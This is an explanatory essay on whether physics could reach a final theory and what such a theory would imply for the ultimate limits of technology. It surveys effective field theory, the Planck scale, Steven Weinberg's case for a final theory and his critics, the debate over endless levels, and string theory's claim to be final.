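# Prospects for a final theory of physics and the limits it would set on technology

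## What is a final theory, and what would it cap?

A final theory of physics would be a set of laws from which all other physical laws follow in principle and which no deeper law explains. The American physicist Steven Weinberg, who shared the 1979 Nobel Prize for helping to unify two forces of nature, popularized the phrase with his 1992 book *Dreams of a Final Theory*. He told Glausiusz in a magazine interview, *Physicist Steven Weinberg*, that such a theory would stand "at the end of the chain of explanations". Nobody has one, and Panov (2025) points out in *Fundamental physics asks philosophers new questions* that physicists treat every theory they now accept as an approximation to something deeper.

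A final theory would matter to technology because no machine can break a law of nature. Physicists who knew the complete laws could in principle say which machines are permanently impossible, whereas those with incomplete laws can say only which machines would contradict what they know so far. How much that difference matters depends on where the present laws fall short.

### The known laws

The Standard Model, assembled in the early 1970s, is the quantum theory of the known particles and every known force except gravity. According to CERN's *The Standard Model*, matter comes in twelve kinds of particle: six quarks, two of which make up protons and neutrons, and six leptons, which include the electron and the very light neutrinos. These particles act on one another by exchanging others. Gluons carry the strong force, which holds nuclei together, photons carry electromagnetism, and the W and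 Z bosons carry the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. In 2012, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the last of the theory's particles, the Higgs boson, which is connected with the origin of mass. The theory has passed almost every laboratory test, but it has well-known gaps. Besides leaving out gravity, it contains no particle that would account for dark matter, the unseen mass whose pull astronomers detect in galaxies. It also doesn't explain why so little antimatter survived the big bang, or why quarks and leptons come in three families with such different masses.

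General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, is the theory of gravity. Mass and energy curve space and time, and bodies in free fall follow the straightest available paths, which is why planets orbit the Sun. The theory does not include quantum mechanics, and it treats spacetime as smooth, with a definite shape everywhere. Weinberg (1998) wrote that the theory in its 1915 form "appears almost logically inevitable", and he offered it as an example of how reverence for great theories can keep physicists from reassessing where those theories fit in a final one. For weak gravitational fields, such as the Earth's, physicists combine general relativity with the Standard Model. Some call this combination the Core Theory, and some regard it as already complete for everyday matter.

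A final theory would have to include a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists do not yet have. As Crowther (2025) explains in *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?*, physicists take both general relativity and quantum theory to apply to everything, but in practice they use the first for large things and the second for small ones. This fails where a great deal of energy sits in a tiny space, as in the cores of black holes and the first instants of the universe, at densities of perhaps 10⁹³ grams per cubic centimetre. The obvious ways of combining the two theories also have problems. If physicists treat gravity like the other forces, their calculations give infinite answers. Calculations in electromagnetism do too, but a few measured constants absorb those infinities. Gravity would need infinitely many constants, and infinitely many experiments to measure them. If physicists instead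 keep gravity classical and couple it to quantum matter, other infinities appear. Quantum mechanics began with experimental results that nobody could explain, but no observation has yet required a quantum theory of gravity. Crowther finds that theoretical and philosophical worries have driven the search for one.

A short calculation gives the energy at which quantum theory and general relativity start to conflict. Quantum theory spreads a particle of mass m over a length of roughly ħ/mc, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. General relativity assigns the same mass a radius of roughly Gm/c², where G is Newton's constant of gravity, and a mass squeezed inside that radius forms a black hole. As m grows, the first length shrinks and the second increases, until they meet at m = √(ħc/G). This is the Planck scale. *Renormalizability, fundamentality and a final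 theory* (Crowther and Linnemann, 2017) puts its energy at about 1.22 × 10²⁸ electronvolts (eV) and its length at 1.62 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, and breaking a chemical bond takes a few of them.

| Process or object | Energy in eV | Fraction of the Planck energy |
|---|---|---|
| Making or breaking one chemical bond | a few | a few × 10⁻²⁸ |
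| Fusing one pair of heavy hydrogen nuclei | about 10⁷ | about 10⁻²¹ |
| Mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle | about 2 × 10¹¹ | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| One proton collision at the Large Hadron Collider | about 10¹³ | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Planck scale | about 10²⁸ | 1 |

The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's 27-kilometre accelerator, is the most energetic ever built. It collided protons at 13.6 trillion eV in the run that ended in June 2026, according to CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026). The four-year upgrade now under way will bring far more collisions at nearly the same energy. The Planck scale is about 10^15 times higher in energy.

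### Why ignorance at high energy does little harm at low energy

Physicists can calculate the properties of atoms to many decimal places without knowing what happens across those fifteen powers of ten, because the Standard Model is an effective field theory. Such a theory is accurate below a stated energy, called the cutoff, and unknown processes at higher energy appear in it only as small corrections. In his lectures, *Introduction to effective field theories* (2009), Andrey Grozin classes every present theory this way, since nobody knows physics up to infinite energy. He writes that the one exception would be a theory of everything, "if such a thing exists".

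To build an effective theory, physicists write down every interaction among the known particles that the theory's symmetries permit, and sort the interactions by their units. They measure mass, energy and inverse length in units of energy. Each term in the Lagrangian, the formula that defines the theory, must then have units of energy to the fourth power. If the fields in an interaction already have units of energy to the sixth power, the coefficient must be a plain number divided by Λ², where Λ is the cutoff. In a process of energy E, a factor of E² balances the 1/Λ², so the interaction changes the ordinary result by a fraction of about (E/Λ)².

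Chemistry involves energies of 10 eV or less. If unknown physics first appears at Λ = 10¹¹ eV, roughly the mass of the heaviest known particles, the ratio of the two energies is 10⁻¹⁰, and the correction to chemistry is about the square of that, 10⁻²⁰. Even the best atomic clocks, with errors near one part in 10¹⁸, could not detect a shift that small. If unknown physics first appears at the Planck scale instead, the correction falls to about 10⁻⁵⁴.

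One kind of interaction has only a single power of Λ in the denominator, but its effect appears to be smaller than the squared term because its scale is much higher. At the Λ in the same example, its effect would be E/Λ, or 10⁻¹⁰, which would spoil the estimate. This interaction changes the number of leptons, which no process has been seen to do, and it would give neutrinos their tiny masses. Weinberg's *Effective Field Theory, Past and Future* (2009) infers from neutrino experiments a scale of about 10²⁵ eV for it, which makes its effect at 10 eV about 10⁻²⁴.

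The method has worked in cases where physicists know the deeper theory. Pions are short-lived particles made of quarks, but physicists can describe slow pions without mentioning quarks, using a series in powers of energy divided by about 1.2 × 10⁹ eV. Weinberg, who developed that description, came to see the Standard Model the same way, as "one term in a much more general theory" (*On the Development of Effective Field Theory*, 2021). His 2009 paper extends this view to gravity. Einstein's equations would be the leading term of a longer series whose other terms are too small to notice at ordinary energies. *Unified Yet Non-fundamental* (2026), a history of his early thinking, traces the shift partly to a theorem that Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone published in 1975.

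*Effective Theories with Dark Matter Applications* (2021) explains that, under suitable conditions, the effects of heavy particles on low-energy experiments shrink as inverse powers of their mass. This result, the decoupling theorem, covers only heavy particles, so the estimate does not apply to light ones. A light particle that barely interacts with ordinary matter could exist at energies well below any cutoff, and experimenters have to search for it directly.

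### Final, unified or merely last

Low-energy predictions are insulated from deeper physics and so reveal little about it, which makes it hard to know when physics has reached the end. Inconsistent terminology adds to the difficulty. Panov uses "final theory" and "theory of everything" interchangeably, while Crowther and Linnemann reserve "final theory" for a single unified theory. The two ideas are worth keeping apart.

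A theory of everything is a single theory that covers all known forces and particles, but it might still rest on assumptions that something deeper explains. In *The Final Theory of Physics*, Baumgarten (2017) gives examples of what a unified theory could postulate, such as the number of dimensions of space or the existence of a certain kind of string. Such a theory would account for all the known facts without explaining why nature is built that way.

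A final theory need not be unified. If the Standard Model and a separate quantum theory of gravity were both exactly true, with nothing more fundamental beneath either, the pair would be final, though Crowther and Linnemann expect that many physicists would refuse to believe it and keep searching. A quantum theory of gravity also need not be final or unified to succeed, so physicists could find one and still be far from a final theory. Crowther asks only that it describe the places where both general relativity and quantum theory seem necessary, and take the lessons of both into account.

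Some writers expect more of a final theory. Baumgarten holds that it must show that the laws could not have been otherwise, with no constants of nature put in by hand, and Weinberg himself wrote of the "logical rigidity" he hoped to find. Working out the limits of technology doesn't require this. An engineer who wants to know whether a signal can outrun light needs the true law, but doesn't need a proof that every possible universe must share it.

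Physics might also stop at a last theory, which is simply the one it happens to end with. Baumgarten mentions this possibility in a footnote and sets it aside, but it may be the more worrying one for technology. Experiments could become too expensive, or the mathematics too hard, while deeper laws remain undiscovered. The people who held a last theory might be unable to tell it from a final one. Crowther and Linnemann give the example of quantum chromodynamics, the part of the Standard Model that describes the strong force. Its equations give sensible answers up to any energy, but it may still be an approximation to something more basic, and we would need evidence from outside the theory to know. A civilisation with only a last theory could therefore believe a technology to be impossible when undiscovered laws would allow it.

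### Ceilings and other limits

A ceiling is the most that any technology could achieve in some respect, given the laws of nature. The laws set the ceilings, not our theories about them. For example, the speed of light limited travel long before anyone measured it. A final theory would add reliable knowledge of where the ceilings are.

Most of the limits engineers meet are far stricter than those set by the laws of physics. For example, the nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light-years away. If nothing can travel faster than light, a probe would take at least 4.2 years to get there by clocks on Earth, however much money was spent on it. Long before the probe approaches that speed, its builders may run short of resources such as fuel or materials, or fail to find funding. They may also fail to work out how to shield it against dust at such speeds, even though a workable shield is physically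 possible. New laws of physics could change the light-speed limit, but the other limits can change while the laws stay the same.

The difficulty of finding a design belongs on the list separately, because it persists even when the laws are fully known. Roger Penrose, reviewing Weinberg's book in The New York Review of Books (1993), described a final theory as governing matter, living or not, in the finest detail. But laws that govern matter can still be too hard to calculate with. Weinberg told Glausiusz that scientists already know the principles behind the atmosphere and oceans but cannot forecast the weather more than a few weeks ahead. In his essay for TIME, *Will We Have A Final Theory Of Everything?*, he named protein folding as a problem that awaited radically better methods of calculation. Biologists can now predict the folded shapes of most proteins without having needed any new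 law of physics.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, as stated in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that people will eventually have "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". They might not use all of them. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could fail. A possible technology might be so hard to develop that endless effort would never produce it, for instance because it requires an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody can test in parts. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so.

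Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines technological maturity as attaining capabilities that allow a level of economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved".

The conjecture depends on what "possible" and "feasibly" mean. In the 2009 paper, a possible technology is one consistent with "physical laws and material constraints". Physical laws and resources therefore determine which technologies are possible, while difficulty might keep people from developing all of them. The short version in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* entry covers all capabilities that the laws of physics allow, omitting both the material constraints and the restriction to important basic capabilities. Both versions refer to the true laws of physics, whatever they are.

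However, anyone drawing up the list has only the known laws to work from. Bostrom recommends a method he takes from the engineer Eric Drexler, "theoretical applied science", which uses simulation and reasoning from "established physical laws" to study devices that nobody can yet build. A list made this way can exclude a device that deeper laws may permit, or include one that may fail under conditions in which nobody has tested the theory. The risk depends on the energies involved. Heavy undiscovered particles would alter the calculation for a machine that works at chemical energies by something like one part in 10²⁰, but physicists have no established theory from which to calculate how a machine would behave near the Planck scale.

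## Why did Steven Weinberg expect a final theory, and what did his critics answer?

Weinberg thought that laws deeper than the Standard Model exist, and that the search for them will eventually reach laws that no deeper laws explain. He based this on how explanations in different sciences had come to fit together since Newton, not on any particular candidate theory. He made the argument in a Cambridge lecture, which Nature printed as *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony* (1987), and at greater length in *Dreams of a Final Theory*. According to Penrose's review in The New York Review of Books, Weinberg answered an unqualified "yes" to whether a final theory exists, and thought it plausible that physicists of the time could find it.

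### Arrows of explanation

The argument has five steps:

1. When scientists discover a general truth about nature, they can ask why it is true. The answer consists partly of accidents and partly of other general truths.
2. Explanation has a direction. Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and Kepler's laws do not explain Newton's.
3. If we follow these arrows of explanation back from any science, they converge on a common source in the physics of very small things.
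4. As physicists get closer to the source, the laws they find become simpler, more coherent and harder to alter.
5. The convergence should therefore come to an end, in laws that no deeper law explains.

Weinberg admitted that he could not define "explain" precisely. The order of discovery doesn't show which law explains which, because Newton and others worked out the law of gravity from Kepler's laws. Formal logic doesn't show it either, since any two true statements imply each other in the logician's sense. He relied on a shared intuition that Newton's laws are deeper than Kepler's, which he thought had something to do with their greater generality.

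In *Dreams*, Weinberg follows one chain of explanations that starts from the whiteness of chalk. He took the subject from an 1868 lecture by the biologist Thomas Huxley. Chalk looks white because it reflects all the colours of visible light about equally. Light comes in photons, and a material absorbs a photon strongly only when the photon's energy matches a step between two energy levels of its electrons. Visible photons carry about 2 to 3 eV. The electrons in calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, need around 6 eV for the first step, so they absorb ultraviolet light but hardly any visible light.

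Quantum mechanics explains why the energy levels are that far apart, given the charges and masses of electrons and nuclei. The Standard Model explains what holds the nuclei together and where the electric force comes from, but not why the electron is about 2,000 times lighter than the particles in the nucleus. Physicists measure that number and put it into the theory, so the chain of explanation stops there for now.

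Nobody has calculated every link of such a chain. Weinberg pointed out in 1987 that chemists could derive the behaviour of small molecules from quantum mechanics, and could do the same for DNA with a big enough computer and enough patience. Physicists had no method for calculating the energy levels of an iron nucleus, even with unlimited computing time. Most of them were nevertheless convinced that the Standard Model explains nuclei "in principle", though Weinberg was not sure what the phrase meant.

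The chain also includes accidents. Chalk exists because sea creatures left their shells on the seabed over millions of years, and no law of physics required those creatures to evolve. Weinberg always made an exception for such accidents, and for the initial conditions of the universe, which some theorists hope to derive from the laws.

Weinberg called the convergence of the arrows "perhaps the greatest scientific discovery of all". He named it objective reductionism because he regarded it as a fact about nature, not a plan for how scientists should work. A forecaster may do better to think about cold fronts than about molecules, but as Weinberg wrote in a 1995 essay for The New York Review of Books, there are no laws of weather independent of the laws of physics. The philosopher Mary Midgley had asked how the language of physics could convey that George was allowed home from prison on Sunday.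 Weinberg replied that he knew of no physicist who wanted to use physics for that.

The same essay separates grand reductionism from petty reductionism. Grand reductionism is the view that nature is the way it is because of simple universal laws, to which all other scientific laws can in some sense be reduced. Petty reductionism is the view that things behave as they do because of what they are made of. A diamond, for example, is hard because of how its carbon atoms fit together. Weinberg defended only the grand kind. Einstein, for example, explained Newton's theory of gravity with a new principle, without finding any smaller parts. The idea of parts even starts to break down for elementary particles. Physicists say loosely that a proton consists of three quarks, but a quark seen closely enough has a cloud of other particles around it, which occasionally include protons.

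### Laws that cannot bend

Even if all the arrows converge, physicists might keep finding deeper theories beneath the Standard Model forever. Weinberg also mentioned that the arrows might go round in a circle. Some constants of nature may have no explanation except that with other values nobody would be alive to ask about them. Physics would then explain why scientists exist, and their existence would explain those constants.

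Weinberg expected a final theory mainly because the laws of physics seemed to be getting more rigid. Newton could have replaced his inverse-square law with an inverse-cube law without changing any of his other ideas. Einstein could not have, because general relativity requires an inverse-square law for weak gravity and slow-moving bodies. In *Dreams*, Weinberg guessed that a final theory would be so rigid that any small change would produce logical absurdities, and he compared it to fine porcelain, which breaks when bent.

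Quantum mechanics was Weinberg's best example. Its equations are linear, which means that the sum of two solutions is also a solution. In the late 1980s he tried adding small nonlinear terms. Experimenters looked for their effects and found none, and other theorists showed that his altered version would let people send signals faster than light. He concluded that quantum mechanics might survive as an exact part of the final theory rather than as an approximation.

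Such rigidity would explain why the laws are not slightly different, but not why these laws hold instead of some completely different set. Weinberg accepted this. When the science journalist John Horgan asked him in 2015 whether science's final answer to "Why?" might be "Because", he answered "Maybe". In the same interview, Scientific American's *Nobel Laureate Steven Weinberg Still Dreams of Final Theory*, he said that physics would never explain why there is something rather than nothing.

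Weinberg's own work on effective field theory weakens the argument from rigidity. As a student he was impressed that the quantum theory of electromagnetism worked only with the simplest kinds of interactions, because others produced unmanageable infinities. This seemed to explain why the theory was so simple, but he acknowledged in *On the Development of Effective Field Theory* that the explanation works only if the theory is fundamental. If the Standard Model is an effective field theory, it looks simple because the more complicated interactions are too weak to notice at low energy. Many different high-energy theories would produce the same simplicity, so it is poor evidence that physicists are close to a final theory.

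### The Super Collider

Weinberg made his case for a final theory while he was campaigning for an accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, and two of his best-known critics first confronted him over whether the government should pay for it. The Reagan administration decided in January 1987 to go ahead with the collider, a ring about 53 miles around with an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. It would have accelerated two proton beams to 2 × 10¹³ eV each, for collisions about three times as energetic as those at the Large Hadron Collider.

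The Super Collider was meant to show why the weak force differs so much from electromagnetism. If the Higgs boson was the reason and had a mass below about 8.5 × 10¹¹ eV, the machine would detect it. Otherwise, W bosons would have to interact strongly with one another, and the machine could detect that. The Higgs boson has a mass of about 1.25 × 10¹¹ eV, well below that limit.

Weinberg testified to Congress in April 1987, knowing that Philip Anderson and James Krumhansl, two leading solid-state physicists, would oppose the project. He agreed with them that their field was just as profound as his and that money spent on it was more likely to bring technological advances soon. He argued instead that particle physics is closer to the source of all explanations. Castellani (2000), in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories*, traces this argument to disputes of the 1960s over why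 governments should pay for research so far from everyday use.

Congress cancelled the Super Collider in 1993. The savings went into the general budget, not to other sciences, as some opponents had hoped. According to The New Atlantis' *Steven Weinberg Glimpses the Promised Land* (2019), Weinberg at first blamed fellow physicists who had testified against the collider, and later the International Space Station, which competed for funds and was also seen as a Texas project. A senator had told him that all hundred senators supported the collider, but that only two would once a site was chosen.

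### Objections to its importance

Anderson had set out his position fifteen years before the hearings, in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that the same fundamental laws control everything, including our minds and bodies, but he rejected the constructionist hypothesis, which he defined as "the ability to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe".

His first example was ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws are the same for the pyramid and its inverted form, and the molecule alternates between them because the nitrogen passes between the hydrogens and back about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had seen the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride invert, and sugar molecules from living things, with about 40 atoms, never turn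 into their mirror images. Physicists call it broken symmetry when large objects settle into one form or the other even though the laws are symmetrical.

Anderson thought nobody working only from the equations would have predicted such behaviour. Superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, is another case of broken symmetry. Physicists took 30 years to explain it after they already had every fundamental law they needed.

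Weinberg agreed with nearly all of this. He cited Anderson's title with approval and accepted that scientists need new concepts at each level. But he replied that superconductors still behave as they do because of the particles in them. Anderson considered research at every level equally fundamental, while Weinberg thought particle physics had a special claim because it was nearer the source. Castellani finds that the two sides accepted the same facts but disagreed about what those facts implied for the importance of different sciences.

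Anderson went a little further in his review of *Facing Up* (2002), a collection of Weinberg's essays. He wrote that science is "more web than tree", because some principles connect many sciences without depending on the details of the underlying fields. One of his examples is evolution by natural selection, which would occur under many different laws of physics as long as something could copy itself with inherited variations. Weinberg denied that biology has any free-standing principles, and physics is needed to explain why our universe contains things that copy themselves. Anderson's claim and Weinberg's can both be true, and neither counts against a final theory.

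Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, had called Weinberg "an uncompromising reductionist". Mayr mainly objected to the belief that knowing a system's smallest components is enough to explain it. Weinberg didn't hold that belief, and he told his Cambridge audience that biologists and solid-state physicists probably already knew all the particle physics they needed.

More specifically, Mayr doubted that discoveries at the Super Collider "would make any contribution whatsoever to our understanding of the middle world", which he defined as the range from the atom to the Solar System. In a published reply, Weinberg compared a final theory to general relativity. Einstein's theory gave astronomers little help in calculating orbits, apart from a tiny anomaly in Mercury's, but it explained why Newton's theory worked. It also predicted things nobody had been looking for, such as black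 holes.

This exchange matters for technology because nearly every machine works in Mayr's middle world. In his reply, Weinberg promised a deeper understanding of that world, but no new abilities in it. He expected a deeper theory to predict new phenomena, as general relativity had, but gave no reason to think engineers could use them.

Horgan made the objection about usefulness most bluntly, arguing in his 1996 book *The End of Science* (the source of Scientific American's *Profile of Steven Weinberg*) that a final theory might have neither practical value nor human meaning. Weinberg had already conceded most of this when they met in 1995. He said it was too much to ask that the theory make the world understandable to people without mathematical training, and that it would give no moral guidance. He found applied string theory "hard to conceive", but warned that many people had failed to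 foresee the uses of scientific discoveries.

Thirty years later, Horgan (2025), in *Steven Weinberg's Pointless Final Theory*, wrote that Weinberg's theory "won't yield any practical benefits" and asked why anyone should care. That is a stronger claim than Weinberg made. Weinberg valued the theory because he thought it would be the bedrock of all other knowledge and hoped it would clear away superstition.

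### Objections to finding it, or to its existence

In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), Robert Laughlin and David Pines, two theorists of solid matter, argued that the deepest laws might be impossible to discover from available experiments. They began with ordinary matter, whose basic equation physicists already know. If a computer needs N numbers to describe one particle, it needs N^k to describe k of them, so nobody can solve the equation accurately for more than about ten particles. Yet some properties of large objects have exact values. The magnetic flux through a superconducting ring, for example, comes in whole-number multiples of hc/2e, where h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and e the electron's charge.

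Laughlin and Pines attributed this exactness to "higher organizing principles", which would hold even if the underlying equation were different. They suggested that the Standard Model might be a similar case. They did not deny that something lies beneath it, but physicists might learn as little about it from low-energy experiments as they learn about the arrangement of a crystal's atoms from long sound waves passing through the crystal.

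Weinberg had no reason to dispute the exactness. His 1986 paper, *Superconductivity for Particular Theorists*, derived the main properties of superconductors from broken symmetry, without using the details of any metal. But the result still depends on the deeper laws. The 2e in the formula is the charge of a pair of electrons, and the broken symmetry comes from electromagnetism. The organising principle would therefore hold under many, but not all, changes to the underlying laws.

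He also agreed that the Standard Model's simplicity reveals little about the theory beneath it. He was more hopeful about indirect evidence. The Standard Model's simplest interactions happen to conserve certain quantities, such as the number of quarks minus the number of antiquarks, although no deep principle requires it. A deeper theory could break these accidental rules, and experimenters could notice even a very rare violation, such as the decay of a proton. Weinberg expected someone to see such a process sooner or later, but nobody had by the time of his 2020 lecture.

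The philosopher Nancy Cartwright disputed that the arrows of explanation converge. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she argued that the laws of nature form a patchwork, in which each law holds in its own area and perhaps none holds everywhere. Physicists get their most precise laws from experiments that shield a few causes from all others. She used the philosopher Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blowing around a city square. No physicist can calculate where the note will land, and Cartwright saw no good reason to assume that the laws of mechanics determine its path.

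Unlike Anderson's objection, this one would rule out a final theory if it were correct. It would also make the limits of technology less certain, because a limit established in the laboratory might fail elsewhere. Weinberg answered claims of separate laws in general with a historical example. Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger, two founders of quantum mechanics, believed that the physics of their day could not account for life. Biochemists later solved the problem that had troubled Schrödinger by learning how enzymes work, and they needed no special laws. One such success doesn't prove that physics covers everything, but Cartwright's banknote example shows only that the calculation is too hard. A stronger case for a patchwork of laws would identify a place where a well-tested law stops holding.

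Stephen Hawking suggested that there may be no underlying theory, only approximate theories that agree where they overlap. The historians Tian Yu Cao and Silvan Schweber drew a similar conclusion from effective field theory and proposed an endless series of levels. Castellani replies that effective field theory doesn't settle the matter, because the theory above any cutoff could be another effective theory or a fundamental one. Weinberg rejected Hawking's suggestion, but he had no proof that a final theory exists. He told Horgan in 1995 that physicists could never prove a theory final, but would stop questioning it once it accounted for every particle mass and the strength of every force.

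### Weinberg's later views

Weinberg told Scientific American in 2015, "I still expect there to be a final theory", but he had become less confident that people would discover it this century.

Weinberg changed his mind more about quantum mechanics. In 1995 he thought its paradoxes were probably just puzzles in how physicists talk about it. Twenty years later he said the best hope of resolving them was a new theory, to which quantum mechanics would be only a good approximation. In his essay *The Trouble with Quantum Mechanics*, which The New Atlantis discusses, he suggested that the equations of quantum mechanics might need extra terms. He had once expected such small changes to lead to absurdity, so suggesting them meant he had lost confidence in his best example of a rigid law.

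Weinberg's late lectures describe two very different ways that physics might end. In *Effective Field Theory, Past and Future*, he reported calculations suggesting that general relativity and the Standard Model, with all their small extra terms, might hold at every energy. The usual difficulty is that gravity becomes stronger as energy rises, with a strength at energy E of roughly (E/Planck energy)², which passes 1 at the Planck scale and keeps growing. In what Weinberg called an asymptotically safe theory, Newton's constant would shrink at high energy, so gravity's strength would level off. Physicists would then not need strings or any other new ingredients. He wrote in *Living with Infinities* (2009) that "we may be closer to the final underlying theory than is usually thought", though he called this "just possible".

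By 2020 Weinberg thought the underlying theory was more likely to be something like string theory than a field theory. He said so in *On the Development of Effective Field Theory*, which *A Theory of Theories* (2023) identifies as his last published lecture. He put the new physics at energies of around 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ eV, far beyond the reach of any accelerator. He also insisted, against the historian Thomas Kuhn, that successful theories survive as approximations to later ones, and he expected the Standard Model to remain in textbooks as Newton's mechanics has.

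Weinberg's greatest practical worry was money. In his essay *The Crisis of Big Science*, he wrote that physicists could still study neutrinos and look for decaying protons, but that he did not expect significant progress without higher energies. If governments refused to pay for larger accelerators, the search might stop for a generation or more, leaving physicists with whatever theory they had reached by then.

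## Does physics have a deepest level?

Weinberg expected explanations in physics to end in laws that nothing deeper explains. Some physicists and philosophers have argued instead that nature has no deepest level, only an endless series of more accurate theories. Others expect the series to stop at the Planck scale, where the idea of a shorter distance may lose its meaning. If it never stops, nobody will ever know every limit on technology, although the unknown limits may apply at energies that no machine uses.

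### The case for endless levels

The physicist David Bohm wrote in 1957 of an "inexhaustible depth in the properties and qualities of matter". The philosopher Karl Popper held that "there can be no explanation which is not in need of a further explanation". *Is There a Fundamental Level?* (Schaffer, 2003) cites both. Popper's point would hold even if physicists had found the last law, since people could still ask why that law is true. Weinberg accepted this, conceding that science's final answer might be "Because". Bohm's claim was about nature, and he thought experiments would have to settle it. His view also allowed for a finite number of levels.

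In 1993, Cao and Schweber argued from the way physicists build effective theories, usually from the particles they can already detect. According to Crowther's *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014), they concluded that this practice leads to "an endless tower of theories", none of them fundamental. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) quotes a passage in which they regard the traditional hope for "an ultimate stable theory of everything" as a kind of Platonism. But they draw a conclusion about nature from how physicists work. Physicists have to use effective theories until they find something better, which doesn't show that nothing better exists.

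Castellani replied that effective field theory allows either an endless tower of theories or a deepest one. In his 1996 talk *The Triumph and Limitations of Quantum Field Theory*, the physicist David Gross drew a similar lesson from the Standard Model. He argued that any deeper theory would reduce to the Standard Model at low energy if, just below its own energy scale, it looked like a quantum field theory with the symmetries we observe. Gross found this disappointing because it means the Standard Model "tells us little about what the final theory can be".

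Critics of the tower have looked for evidence in the mass of the Higgs boson. In the Standard Model, unknown particles at energy Λ change the square of the Higgs mass by an amount that grows with Λ². If Λ is near the Planck scale, separate contributions must cancel to more than thirty digits to leave the small mass that CERN measured. Low-energy physics would then depend sensitively on high-energy details. *Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass* (2024) cites an argument by Williams that this counts against Cao and Schweber, who described the levels as nearly independent of one another. At most, the argument shows that the levels are connected, and a tower of connected levels could still be endless.

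Even if physics had an endless series of levels, most limits on technology would stay almost fixed, because each higher-energy level would alter chemistry less than the one below it. A level that began at 10¹⁵ eV would change chemistry by only about one part in 10²⁸. The Higgs mass is sensitive to higher levels, but this doesn't change the estimate, because physicists can measure the mass without knowing what produces it. The estimate still doesn't cover undiscovered light particles or machines that work near the energy of an undiscovered level.

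### Must there be a bottom?

Schaffer asked why so many philosophers believe in a bottom level, and found no good evidence for one. He broke the usual argument into three claims and doubted each of them: that physics will one day be complete, that the complete theory will describe particles, and that those particles will have no parts.

He countered the first by listing earlier announcements that physics was nearly finished. In 1894 Albert Michelson thought that most of the grand principles were established. In 1928 Max Born expected physics to be over in six months. In 1979 Stephen Hawking predicted that theoretical physics would be complete by the end of the century, relying on a theory that physicists later dropped. Meanwhile, physicists found that atoms contain electrons and nuclei, that nuclei contain protons and neutrons, and that protons and neutrons contain quarks.

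Schaffer accepted that physics keeps getting deeper and more accurate, but steady improvement doesn't require a last step. The numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on get ever closer to 1, and none of them is the last. Peebles (2024), in *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, similarly describes working physicists as assuming that research approaches a single physical reality, "though not one that need ever be completely known".

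Matter could also divide forever without yielding new laws. The philosopher Blaise Pascal imagined that every speck of matter contains a miniature universe with its own earth and planets, whose specks contain smaller universes in turn. If the same laws applied at each level, physicists could learn all the laws by studying one level. Schaffer called this kind of endless division boring, and wrote that the laws would then give us "all we could ever need for prediction and control". Technology's limits depend on whether new laws stop appearing, so a final theory could set those limits even if matter has no smallest particles.

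### A shortest distance

The main physical reason to expect an end comes from combining gravity with quantum theory. To see something of size d, an experimenter needs a probe with a wavelength no longer than d, and quantum theory gives such a probe an energy of about

E ≈ ħc/d.

A collision of 10¹³ eV at the Large Hadron Collider can therefore reveal details of roughly 2 × 10⁻²⁰ metres. Energy also produces gravity. Leaving out a factor of two, an energy E forms a black hole if it fits inside the radius

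r ≈ GE/c⁴.

For the same collision, r is about 10⁻⁵⁰ metres, far too small to matter. But whenever the experimenter halves d, the energy doubles and so does r. The two lengths, d = ħc/E and r = GE/c⁴, become equal at the Planck scale. With any more energy, the probe creates a black hole wider than the thing the experimenter wanted to see, and no signal from inside can get out. At ten times the Planck energy, the black hole is ten times as wide, so using more energy makes the picture coarser.

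This derivation is a rule of thumb, because it combines general relativity and quantum theory under conditions where nobody has tested either. A quantum theory of gravity might change the rule before any black hole forms. A limit on measurement also doesn't prove that nothing exists at shorter distances. Still, a machine has to interact with whatever it uses, so engineers couldn't exploit a structure that no probe can reach.

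String theory leads to a similar limit for a different reason. The theory replaces point particles with tiny strings, whose different vibrations appear as different particles, including one that carries gravity. Gross explained that a string grows as it gains energy. A measurement made with strings of energy E is therefore blurred by about ħc/E + GE/c⁴, which is never less than twice the Planck length.

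Another argument comes from the extra dimensions in string theory. The theory needs nine dimensions of space, so six must be curled up too small for us to notice. Suppose one of these is a circle of radius R. A string can travel around the circle, and in quantum theory its energy of motion comes only in whole-number multiples of ħc/R. The string can also wrap around the circle like a rubber band, which takes energy in whole-number multiples of ħcR/l², where l is a fixed length called the string length. If R is 10l, the energy steps are small for motion and large for wrapping. If R is l/10, the two step sizes swap, so the complete list of energies is the same.

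Every other measurable quantity also stays the same, so a circle of radius R is physically equivalent to one of radius l²/R. String theorists call this relation T-duality. Shrinking the circle below l has the same effects as enlarging it, so l is the smallest physically meaningful radius.

### String theory's claim to be final

Many physicists concluded from such results that if string theory is right at the string length, it is right at every length. The philosopher Richard Dawid (2018), in *Chronic Incompleteness, Final Theory Claims, and the Lack of Free Parameters*, gives two more reasons for thinking the theory could be final. It covers every force and particle, so physicists wouldn't need a successor to unify it with something else. It also has no adjustable dimensionless numbers whose values a successor would have to explain.

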